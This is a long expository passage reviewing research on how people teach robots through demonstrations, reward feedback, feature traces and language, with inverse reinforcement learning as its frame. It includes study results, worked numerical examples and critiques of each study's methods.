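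In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) tested whether such gains last once the guidance is gone. They ran one experiment with a simulated robot arm and another with a real one, each with 32 novices. The computer chose the arm's position, and the participant drew an arrow to show the force or movement the arm should use there. During practice, the trained group also saw the ideal arrow. After the ideal arrows were removed, the simulated arm's error was still 51% lower than before training, and 50% lower on a skill the group had not practised. On the real arm, the error on the unpractised skill fell by 77%.

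The control groups practised just as much and watched the robot perform what it had learned, but they didn't reliably improve. At first, people tended to draw long arrows pointing straight at the target. Most of the control group later varied the direction of their arrows but not the length. They evidently couldn't work out what to change from watching the robot fail.

In these experiments, the robot fitted a formula that maps positions to movements rather than inferring a reward function. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, came closer to teaching rewards. Their 20 novices gave a numerical reward to each of eight movements, and the robot used these numbers to learn which movements were best. Ten novices saw the ideal reward next to their own during training. Some ideal rewards were counterintuitive. In one practice example, the movement that reached the target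 in a single step had the lowest reward because the reward function penalised large movements.

Training reduced the errors in people's rewards by 83% and the error in the robot's path by 89% for the skill they had practised. For a new skill, their rewards were 64% more accurate. The robot's error fell by 70%, which the paper's abstract presents as an improvement, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = .27). Sun and colleagues suggest that the robot's path was a poor measure of the teaching because several ways of moving earned the same total reward. The evidence about people's rewards is also weaker than it looks. The p-values are smaller than this kind of test can produce with ten people, so the researchers probably treated all 80 rewards as independent.

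The group's most recent study, *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, used a real robot arm and augmented reality. Variation between demonstrations had harmed learning in simulation, so ten novices practised lifting a prism consistently. As they practised, a headset showed them a corridor to move through, the correct gripper angle and a speed limit. Ten others did the same 90 practice demonstrations without these cues. Everyone then gave 30 new demonstrations of each task without cues, and the researchers trained a new robot policy on each person's set.

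| Task | Robot's success, trained teachers | Robot's success, untrained teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Prism, before training | 14% | 17% |
| Prism, after training | 75% | 15% |
| Cube, before training | 22% | 22% |
| Cube, after training | 91% | 25% |
| Two objects in order, after training | 55% | 0% |
| Avoiding an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

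After training, the trained group's robots succeeded an average of 63 percentage points more often with the prism and the cube, and 55 points more often with the two objects. With the prism and the cube, every trained participant improved more than every untrained one. Two months later, after no further training, the trained group's advantage was smaller, but the tasks were also new, so it's unclear how much people had forgotten.

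Ten other novices practised the same tasks with a system that gave live warnings about speed, collisions and positions the robot couldn't reach. The warnings stayed on while they recorded their final demonstrations, yet their robots succeeded only 20% of the time with the prism, 27% with the cube and never with the two objects. The difference might come from the information the two systems gave, or from one giving it as a lesson and the other as live warnings.

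These robots copied behaviour rather than inferring rewards, so the results may not apply to IRL. The training taught people to repeat much the same movement, whereas a learner using IRL gains more from seeing the demonstrator face a different choice. Training that improves demonstrations for a robot that copies behaviour could make them worse for one that infers rewards.

Training of this kind also requires knowing the right answer in advance. The researchers could show people an ideal arrow, reward or path because they had chosen the task themselves, but nobody can do this for a person who wants to teach a robot their own preferences. That person could still practise on tasks with known answers, if the skill transfers to teaching their own. The results with new objects and tasks are encouraging, but an equivalent study for robots that infer rewards would have to train people to choose informative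 situations.

### How the robot's behaviour affects the teacher

People also adjust their teaching to what they think the robot has understood. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014), 59 adults taught a humanoid robot everyday actions. The movement itself mattered for some actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge, while only the final position mattered for others, such as hanging up a phone. During each demonstration, the robot followed the action with its eyes, looked around at random or stared ahead. Afterwards, it either copied the whole movement or moved straight to the end position.

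The researchers told participants that the robot would try to replicate their movements, but had fixed its responses in advance, and it always repeated a given action in the same way. Its responses still influenced how people demonstrated. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 papers on human–robot teaching and found the same problem in other studies of robots that don't learn. Teachers exaggerated their actions or changed the timing because the robot seemed responsive, but this didn't change what it did later.

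A different problem arises when a robot gives no sign that it is learning. Dallas and colleagues found that when robots learned only after the teacher had finished, demonstrations tended to be repetitive or overly cautious. In one study they reviewed, a robot changed its position between demonstrations. People then thought it more important to vary their demonstrations, and the robot learned better from them, even though it still did all its learning at the end.

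The tile demonstrators and the teachers on the foreign planet got no feedback from the learner. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a teacher that observes the learner's current behaviour before choosing each demonstration, as a driving instructor might practise parking next with a student who struggles to park. In a simulated driving task, the learner improved much faster with this teacher than with randomly chosen demonstrations. A teacher that had only a rough estimate of the learner's behaviour, and didn't know how the learner learned, did almost as well as one with full knowledge of the learner.

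Human teachers may need more explicit feedback, since watching the robot perform didn't help Zhu's control groups. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by giving it sets of tokens. Some of them wrote down what each set was meant to teach, and a language model compared this with what the robot had learned. A person might want to teach "different shapes and colours" but choose tokens with three colours and only two shapes, so the robot would learn only the colour rule. Feedback about such mismatches produced better teaching than feedback about the robot's performance or no feedback, and it reduced misconceptions about how the robot learned. The robot learned rules from examples rather than rewards from demonstrations, but a robot that uses IRL could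 give the same kind of feedback by reporting which colours it has inferred are safe.

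## Features the teacher leaves unclear

A robot can report what it has learned, but the teacher then has to work out what is missing. Merker and colleagues designed a method that lets the robot look for the gaps itself. In their example, a person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. When the robot later moves on its own, it keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

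Merker and colleagues call a feature underspecified if it matters to the teacher but the demonstrations contain too little information about it. For example, a teacher may care how close a cup gets to a laptop but be unable to control everything at once. The demonstrations could look the same as if the teacher didn't care. Researchers have long tried to get robots to work out from demonstrations which features matter, as in Calinon, Guenter and Billard's *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*. But Merker and colleagues point out that IRL methods usually take inconsistent behaviour as evidence of a low reward weight. If the teacher was merely distracted, the robot wrongly learns that the feature matters little.

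### A separate level of attention for each feature

The Boltzmann model has one temperature, so a careless person is equally careless about everything. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature its own attention parameter, β:

P(j | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁(j) + β₂w₂f₂(j) + …)

As before, w and f are the reward weights and feature counts. Each feature's β works like an inverse temperature. The higher β is, the more consistently the person acts on that feature.

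If β is 0 for the distance to the laptop, that term disappears from the formula. Each demonstration then has the same probability whether the weight is 0, 2 or 200, so the learner's belief about the weight doesn't change.

An attention parameter above 0 doesn't fully solve the problem, because each weight appears only multiplied by its attention parameter. A weight of 2 with an attention of 0.5 produces the same behaviour as a weight of 1 with an attention of 1. More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, so the robot needs other information about what the person attended to.

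Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, studied the reverse problem of inferring what someone attends to when the reward is already known. Their simulated drivers plan as if some objects on the road weren't there, so a driver who overlooks ice may slide into a parked car. From 125 trips per driver, the researchers could estimate a tendency to overlook traffic cones better than a tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that these drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their habits.

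### From variance to a request

Merker and colleagues assume that if people are attending to a feature, its value stays similar from one demonstration to the next, and that if they aren't, it varies widely.

1. Ask a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and drop the others.
2. Measure the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations.
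3. Compare it with two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attend to the feature and one for demonstrators who ignore it.
4. Find the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances together.
5. Name those features to the teacher and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.
6. Learn the reward weights from both sets of demonstrations, using different attention parameters for each set.

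The language model's filter is useful because irrelevant features also vary widely, and asking about them would waste the teacher's time. It also limits the search, since the number of possible sets of neglected features grows from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. The researchers built the reference distributions by simulating demonstrators for each possible combination of attended features. They repeatedly drew ten demonstrations at a time and recorded the variances, which roughly followed chi-squared distributions.

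Suppose that in a person's five demonstrations, the cup tilts by 2, 3, 2, 4 and 4 degrees and passes the laptop at 10, 42, 14, 38 and 26 cm. The variances are 1 for tilt and 200 for distance. Assume that the reference variances for tilt average 1 when people attend to it and 9 when they don't, and that those for distance average 50 and 200. Under chi-squared distributions with these averages, the observed variance in tilt is about 14 times as probable if the person was attending to tilt as if they were ignoring it. The observed variance in distance is about 25 times as probable if they were ignoring distance as if they were attending to it. If all four possible sets of attended features start out equally likely, the posteriors are as follows.

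| Neglected features | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 × 1 | 3.6% |
| Tilt | 1 × 1 | 0.3% |
| Distance | 14 × 25 | 89.6% |
| Both | 1 × 25 | 6.5% |

The robot therefore tells the person that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop.

In a simpler version of the example, suppose each demonstration either keeps the cup upright or tilts it, and either stays away from the laptop or passes close to it. All four combinations are always possible. In 20 initial demonstrations, the person keeps the cup upright 18 times and stays away from the laptop 10 times. After the robot's request, the person gives 10 more demonstrations, keeping the cup upright in only 5 and staying away from the laptop in 9.

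With an attention of 1, the best-fitting weight for each feature is the logarithm of the odds of the better choice.

| Demonstrations used | Weight of an upright cup | Weight of staying away |
|---|---|---|
| Initial only | ln(18/2) = 2.2 | ln(10/10) = 0 |
| Both sets, same attention | ln(23/7) = 1.2 | ln(19/11) = 0.5 |
| Both sets, different attention | ln(18/2) = 2.2 | ln(9/1) = 2.2 |

In the last row, the learner sets attention to distance to 0 in the initial set and attention to tilt to 0 in the new one. It therefore estimates each weight only from demonstrations in which the person was attending to that feature. (Merker and colleagues used a low and a high value that they tuned in simulation.)

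The difference matters if the robot later has to choose between tilting the cup once and passing close to the laptop twice. With the weights from the middle row, tilting loses 1.19 and passing close twice loses 1.09, so the robot passes close to the laptop. With the weights from the last row, tilting loses 2.2 and passing close twice loses 4.4, so it tilts the cup.

But the last row is right only if the person was as careful about the laptop in the second set as about the cup in the first. Suppose the request made them more careful, and they stayed away from the laptop 99% of the time. The estimated weight would rise to 4.6, and the robot would treat the laptop as about twice as important as the cup, although only the person's attention had changed.

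### Simulated teachers

Merker and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the same cup-carrying task they used with a real arm. Simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the task's four features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about. The learned reward improved faster than when the robot asked about randomly chosen features. This held for each of the four features and for pairs, though the size of the advantage varied. Neglecting the cup's height above the table did little harm, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

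The researchers then added four features that didn't matter to the task: the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. When the language model filtered out irrelevant features, the method still did at least as well as random requests.

These teachers fitted the method's assumptions closely. They either attended to a feature throughout or ignored it completely, like the simulated demonstrators used to produce the reference distributions. A real person's attention may come and go within a single movement, and Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out.

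### Twelve people and a real arm

In the study with 12 people and a real arm, Merker and colleagues tested the request but not the detection step. The robot always named the correct feature, and the initial demonstrations were a fixed set rather than each participant's own. Participants also knew from the start that all four features mattered. The study therefore can't show whether the method distinguishes a distracted person from an indifferent one.

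Participants gave three new demonstrations for each task, and the researchers trained a reward function on these together with the initial set. They then calculated the average true reward of the 20 test paths that this function ranked highest, as a fraction of the range across all test paths. This score rose by 0.021 when the robot had named the neglected feature, but fell by 0.018 after a general request and by 0.016 when people had first watched the robot's own attempt. The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant (p < .001 against each alternative) but was only about 4% of the range.

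Those scores come from different learning rules as well as different requests. The researchers used separate attention parameters only when the robot had named the feature. When they used the same parameters for all the demonstrations, the score in that condition fell by 0.017, almost exactly as in the other two. The different weighting accounts for 0.038 of the 0.039 gap between naming the feature and making a general request.

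When they tried the separate parameters in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ .183), although naming the feature still had a slight advantage. People's reports of what they had emphasised suggest why. The table counts the 24 tasks in each condition, two per person.

| Request | Only the neglected feature | The neglected feature and others | Only other features |
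|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| After watching the robot | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Naming the feature | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Even after a general request, most people in Merker and colleagues' study said they had emphasised the neglected feature along with others. Their new demonstrations probably contained useful information about that feature, and the separate parameters keep the initial demonstrations from diluting it.

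The measured gain therefore comes almost entirely from knowing which demonstrations to trust for which feature. The explanation is still useful because it gives the robot a reason to assume that a demonstration is about a particular feature. Without an explanation, the robot would be guessing, and people who watched its attempt missed the neglected feature in 9 of 24 tasks. Even with an explanation, the assumption is only partly right, because in 11 tasks people said they had emphasised other features too. The explanation may also have improved the demonstrations themselves, but by too little to detect with so few participants.

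Naming the feature in an explanation didn't make teaching feel much easier. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, participants averaged 25.6 with an explanation, 28.1 with a general request and 28.3 after watching the robot. These differences weren't significant (p = .48). Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred the general request. Some who liked watching the robot said it gave them a specific path to correct.

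### When variance misleads

The method can overlook a feature that never varies in the training scenes. Suppose the laptop sits in a far corner, so that every path passes it at about 80 cm and the variance is only 4. With the reference distributions from the earlier example, the robot would calculate that the person was about 14 times as likely to be attending to the laptop as ignoring it. It would ask nothing, although the person had no opportunity to show what to do near a laptop. Simulating the reference distributions in the same scene would help, because attentive and inattentive demonstrators would both produce very little variance there and the comparison would favour neither.

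Even when a learner can tell which features are unclear, the scene has to change before new demonstrations can clarify them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a learner that chooses the next scene to be one where it predicts its current estimate of the reward will perform worst. In the paper's example, an expert in a maze always walks to the nearest of three goals, so watching the same maze again never reveals the other two. After three mazes chosen by this method, the learner had located all three goals and most of the dangerous squares.

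Variance can also be high when a person is paying close attention to a feature. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a stove that a robot can pass over when it is off but has to avoid when it is hot. Someone who follows this rule perfectly will demonstrate widely varying distances from the stove. Measuring the variance separately for hot and cold stoves would remove the problem, but the robot has to know that heat matters. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues find this out by showing people two situations and asking in which one the robot better respects a particular feature.

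Deliberate teaching raises variance too, as when Ho and colleagues' demonstrators visited the various safe colours. But someone trained to repeat the same movement will show low variance on every feature, including those they never thought about. Features can also be linked. If the laptop is next to a person, a demonstrator who avoids the person will keep a steady distance from the laptop without considering it. The method treats the variances as independent, so it would count both features as ones the demonstrator attended to.

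A mistaken request for another demonstration can do harm, because the robot then gives little weight to what the first demonstrations showed about that feature, even if they were right. The request may also change how the teacher demonstrates. A person who doesn't care about the laptop, when asked to focus on it, may politely keep the cup far away from it and teach the robot a preference they don't have. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters, which would answer the original question about the coffee cup more directly than another demonstration.

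### Asking for something easier than a demonstration

Someone who struggled to control every feature the first time may struggle again. In a follow-up by the same researchers, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot shows people two simulated paths and asks which they prefer. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and chooses pairs of paths that differ mainly in the neglected features.

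Twelve new participants answered ten such questions per task. Discarding the unreliable estimates improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature to focus on (p < .001 for each). Doing both worked best. Naming the feature also lowered the average workload from about 25 to 17. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 among those who guided the arm in the earlier study. But here too, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, when the robot wrongly flagged a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it started with a worse reward and needed several answers to recover what it had discarded.

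Teachers can also say what matters while they demonstrate. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a language model to identify the relevant parts of the scene from an instruction, then train the reward function to ignore the rest. If the instruction is only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combined language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. However, a person who forgets about the laptop while moving the arm may also forget to mention it, and the robot would learn to ignore it.

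Focusing on one feature has a drawback in questions as well as demonstrations. In the simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, when only one feature was neglected, telling people to consider it alone improved the reward at first and then made it worse. Their answers showed that farther from the laptop was better, but not how much tilt they would accept for the extra distance. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

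## Features the learner does not have

In the study by Merker and colleagues, the robot could measure every feature that mattered, but the teacher neglected some of them. A robot may also lack a feature that matters. If it can't detect laptops, it will record only a longer path when a person carries a cup around one, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't help.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) illustrates the problem with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 per visit. The learner can tell only whether it is in the central cell, and it tries to match the teacher's feature counts. An optimal teacher goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that goes to the left-hand end and alternates between the first two cells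 averages −0.75, but it visits the central cell just as often, so it can't tell the two policies apart.

With this learner, the best performance of the task is the riskiest demonstration, so the teacher can limit the damage by performing worse. Alternating between the central cell and its right-hand neighbour averages only 0.25, but the learner's worst way of matching it is the mirror image, which averages −0.25.

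### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues describe what the learner can see with a matrix A. In a state where the teacher sees the features f(s), the learner sees A·f(s), which may be a subset of the features or a blend of them. They scale the true reward weights w to have length 1 and define the teaching risk as

ρ(A; w) = max w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

Each v is a change in feature counts that the learner can't see. The risk is therefore the most that an invisible change of length 1 can alter the true reward. It is 0 if the learner can see everything that affects the true reward and 1 if it can see none of it, as in the row of cells.

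Suppose the two features are how level a cup stays and how far it is from a laptop, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If the learner sees only the first feature, then A = (1, 0), and the invisible changes have the form (0, t). The largest value of w·v is 0.8 × 1, so the risk is 0.8. If the learner sees only the distance, the risk is 0.6. A single sensor that reports the sum of the two features lowers the risk to (0.8 − 0.6)/√2, or about 0.14, because the invisible changes then raise one feature and lower the other by the same amount, and their effects on the reward mostly cancel.

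The risk limits how much reward the learner can lose. If it matches the teacher's feature counts perfectly as far as it can see, then

|w·(μ_T − μ_L)| ≤ ρ‖μ_T − μ_L‖,

where μ_T and μ_L are the full feature counts of the teacher and the learner. Suppose the teacher's counts are (5, 3), worth 5.4. The learner matches the 5 but ignores the laptop and ends up with (5, 0), worth 3. The loss is 2.4, which is exactly 0.8 times the distance of 3 between the counts.

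If the learner matches the visible counts only approximately, the gap in reward is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρD.

Here ε is an upper limit on the visible mismatch, σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a change the learner can fully see, and D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. Better imitation reduces the first term but not the second.

Haug and colleagues also prove, under a technical smoothness assumption, that if the risk is above zero, optimal behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward function the learner can represent. A Boltzmann learner would have to treat the detour around the laptop as a mistake.

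### Choosing a feature to teach

The second term shrinks only if the learner gains a new feature. A human learner might gain one by hearing that some quantity matters, and a robot might gain one by getting another sensor. Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher has a fixed list of teachable features, because a teacher who could teach any feature would teach the whole reward function as a single feature.

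In each round of their algorithm, the teacher calculates how much teaching risk would remain after adding each feature on the list, and teaches the feature that would leave the least. The learner then trains on demonstrations using its enlarged set of features. The algorithm is greedy, like Cakmak and Lopes's method for choosing demonstrations.

If each teachable feature is a single quantity in the true reward, the risk is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the missing features, so the algorithm picks the missing feature with the largest weight. The algorithm is more useful when sensors blend several quantities. But the risk depends only on the weights and on what the learner sees, not on the scene, so the algorithm might recommend a laptop sensor for a room where every path passes the laptop at the same distance.

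Haug and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation, on 100 random 20 × 20 grids whose rewards depended on 100 features. For each grid, the teacher could choose from 70 randomly selected features. Learners performed significantly better when the teacher used the algorithm than when it picked features at random. They did slightly better again when the teacher simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature and picked the best, but that took far longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm.

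In another set of simulations, learners often did well despite a fairly high risk, so the bound is pessimistic. This was especially true when later rewards counted nearly as much as early ones, because a learner then needed to find only one good area, however far away. No people took part in any of these tests, and the simulated teacher knew exactly what the learner could see, which someone teaching a household robot usually doesn't know.

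### Guiding the robot from strong to weak

A robot can sometimes calculate a missing feature from what its sensors already measure. For example, a robot that tracks the positions of its arm and nearby objects has the information to calculate the distance to a laptop, even if nobody has programmed that distance as a feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced the feature trace, a way for people to teach such a feature directly. The person places the robot's arm where the feature is strongest, such as right above the laptop, and guides it to where the feature is weakest. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions.

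A good demonstration of carrying coffee would never hold the cup over the laptop, so it would give the robot no information about that position. A trace starts there on purpose, which works only because the robot knows the movement is a trace. A literal learner that mistook it for a demonstration could conclude that holding a cup over a laptop is fine.

The robot requests traces when its existing features can't explain a correction. Suppose its only feature is height, and a person shoves the arm sideways and slightly upward to move it away from the laptop. A gentle upward push would have changed the height just as much. The robot compares the effort of the actual push with the least effort that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the difference is large, it infers that the person was responding to a feature it doesn't have.

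The robot then trains a neural network φ that gives each state a feature value. Each state in a trace should have a value at least as high as every later one, so a trace of 31 states provides 31 × 30/2 = 465 comparisons. Ten such traces provide 4,650. There are also 90 pairs of starting points or end points that should have equal values, because every trace is supposed to start at the maximum and end at the minimum. (People can enter a different starting or final value if a trace covers only part of the range.)

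The network's probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ is

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))].

Training minimises

−Σ log P(s > s′) − λ Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)],

where the first sum runs over the ordered pairs, the second over the pairs that should be equal, and λ sets the balance between them. If the network gives the earlier state in an ordered pair a value of 1 and the later one 0, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the total. If it gives both the same value, the pair adds 0.69. For two starting points, the total is lowest when their values are the same.

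Once the network has learned the new feature from the traces, the robot adds the feature to its reward function with a weight of zero. It then uses the earlier correction, which it couldn't explain, to update the weight, which sets how much the feature matters.

### How well traces work

Bobu and colleagues tested traces on a real robot arm with seven joints. They had an expert teach it six features, including height above the table, horizontal distance from a laptop, and a zone around a person that extended farther in front than to the sides. They then measured the error of each learned feature at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The hardest feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape.

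The researchers then compared learning from traces with deep maximum-entropy IRL, which uses only demonstrations to train a neural network that represents the reward. In the first comparison, the robot had two features and lacked a third. It learned from up to ten traces or up to ten demonstrations, which contained more data than the traces. The traces produced a more accurate reward function however much data the robot had.

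In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) added a harder comparison in which the robot started with no features. For a reward that depended on three features, the trace-based method received up to ten traces per feature, plus three demonstrations to set the weights. The deep IRL method received up to 30 demonstrations. Traces again gave more accurate rewards overall. They also led to better paths when the reward depended on two or three features, but not when it depended only on height above the table.

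Twelve people new to the method also taught features, using a mouse to move a simulated arm because the pandemic prevented an in-person study. They practised on one feature, saw what the robot had learned from their traces, and then gave ten traces for each of three other features. The features they taught were much more accurate than untrained networks (p < .0001) and not significantly less accurate than those an expert taught (p = .096), though a real difference could easily go undetected in a study this small.

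| Who gave the traces | What the robot lacked | More accurate reward than deep IRL? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | One feature | Yes (p < .0001) |
| Expert | Every feature | Yes (p < .0001) |
| Novices | One feature | Yes (p < .0001) |
| Novices | Every feature | No significant difference |

In the last two rows, deep IRL had the advantage of an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But experts also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights of the novices' features, so novices never taught a complete reward function.

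All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and 11 were men. The researchers also told them which features to teach, so the study can't show whether someone who dislikes a robot's behavior can work out which feature the robot lacks. Bobu and colleagues add that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know how to trace.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A trace can be ambiguous in the same way as a demonstration. If a cup stands next to the laptop, guiding the arm away from one also guides it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person moves the objects instead. The person drags the laptop away in a virtual scene while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the laptop's position can explain the change.

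When the cup and laptop stood together, none of the models could learn from the arm's movements that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop moved, a model that represented each object by its type, properties and position relative to the arm learned a feature close to the correct one. Bobu and colleagues' method did not, because its inputs include object positions but not what the objects are.

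Ngui and colleagues also tried to teach the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. Two models that represented the scene as a network of objects learned almost completely that a closed cup was safe, but in the simpler tasks both marked far too wide an area around the laptop as dangerous. The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet tested whether other people would know when to move the arm and when to move the object.

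People may also reveal features without trying to teach them. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) describes how to learn features of a robot's behaviour from what users do while exploring that behaviour.

### Features proposed by language models

A person can name the missing feature in one sentence, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop." Several recent methods use language models to turn such knowledge into features. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) uses a language model to pick the relevant features of a scene based on a description of the task. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li et al., 2024), a language model proposes new features to explain demonstrations, and IRL sets the weights. This system, ALGAE, can detect and define a missing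 feature without asking a person.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) generates whole reward functions instead of individual features. A language model writes candidate reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search improves them using expert demonstrations. People can read the code to check what the reward depends on, which they can't easily do with a neural network.

ALGAE only adds features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that can also broaden and remove them. Given the sentence about the laptop, FLEX adds the distance to the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover all electronic devices, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. It then learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

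In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a grid after receiving corrections that called for different kinds of edit. The table shows its reward, scaled from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best). In the "one free edit" column, the language model rewrote the whole list at once.

| Edit needed | Adding only (ALGAE) | Removing only | One free edit | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
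| Broaden | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed these scenarios around FLEX's own three operations, which favours FLEX. They also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer model might be better at rewriting the list without being told which steps to take.

In a further study, 12 people typed corrections to a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. But the researchers had assigned them preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. For someone who cares about a laptop but not a cheap calculator, FLEX would make the feature too broad. FLEX also does not use what a correction implies about the weights, so it would learn nothing from "Stay even further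 away from the laptop" if it already had the relevant feature.

Removing features is risky if the language model makes mistakes. For this reason, Hwang and colleagues penalise the reward function for responding to information that their language model labels irrelevant, rather than deleting that information. Strong evidence from the demonstrations can then still outweigh a wrong label. FLEX deletes the feature, although a later correction can restore it.

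### Showing compared with telling

Robots that take features from language and weights from demonstrations rely on each source being better suited to its job. Two studies of human teachers provide some evidence about this. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had pairs of people play an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles added points, squares subtracted points and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how many points a circle or square added or subtracted. The learner could see the shapes and colours but had to work out how they affected the score.

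The teacher could see the value of every object and, in half of the conditions, the shapes and colours too. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent the learner written messages, and others replayed the round while the learner watched. The final analysis included 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone.

| Teaching | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
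| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |

People who played alone had an average total score of 168 if they could see the objects' values and 59 if they saw only the shapes and colours, as the learners did. Messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours did not help learners on average. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was of little use in the next round, when the objects were in different places. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see the shapes and colours. The interaction between the type of teaching and what the teacher could see was statistically significant (p < .01).

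Demonstrations conveyed less detail than messages, however. The researchers estimated feature weights from each learner's choices in the last three rounds, much as IRL does. Learners who watched demonstrations had a stronger general preference for circles. Only learners who received messages from a teacher who saw the shapes and colours gave enough extra weight to the most valuable kind, such as pink circles.

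In a second paper, *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied how complicated the lesson was. Objects now differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in, which made eight kinds, each worth 1 or −1. The simplest rule, such as "blue is good", depended on one feature. Harder rules, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", depended on combinations. After ten rounds, learners in 208 pairs said what each kind was worth.

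Learners taught through language did better overall than those taught by demonstration, and their advantage grew with the complexity of the rule (p < .001). In the fitted model, learning from messages rather than demonstrations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rule and 3.6 for the most complex. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = .045).

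In a second experiment with 284 pairs, half of the teachers could not see the objects' features. As in 2020, this harmed teaching by language much more than teaching by demonstration (p < .001). With the harder of the two rules, demonstrators found the game easy, but their learners, who had to work out the rule, found it hard.

Most demonstrators in both studies played as well as they could. In the second experiment of the 2023 study, 75% of demonstrations earned the maximum possible score. In the coloured-tile task, by contrast, people who were showing took detours and repeated steps. Demonstrators' own points didn't count in the 2020 game, so they could have collected a single object to draw attention to its value, but Sumers and colleagues found no clear sign of such strategies. The eight-second limit may have discouraged them. More informative demonstrations might have narrowed the gap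 between demonstration and language.

These results seem compatible with those of Haug and colleagues, whose learner fails because it sees the world differently from its teacher. In both games, the learner could always see the features that determined an object's value, and only the teacher sometimes couldn't. A learner who watches someone collect three circles can notice the shape even if the demonstrator can't. If the learner couldn't see shapes, it would have to guess what the demonstrations meant, and the word "circle" wouldn't help. A language model faces the same limit when it writes a feature for a robot. It can turn "laptop" into a distance only if the robot can find out where the laptop is.
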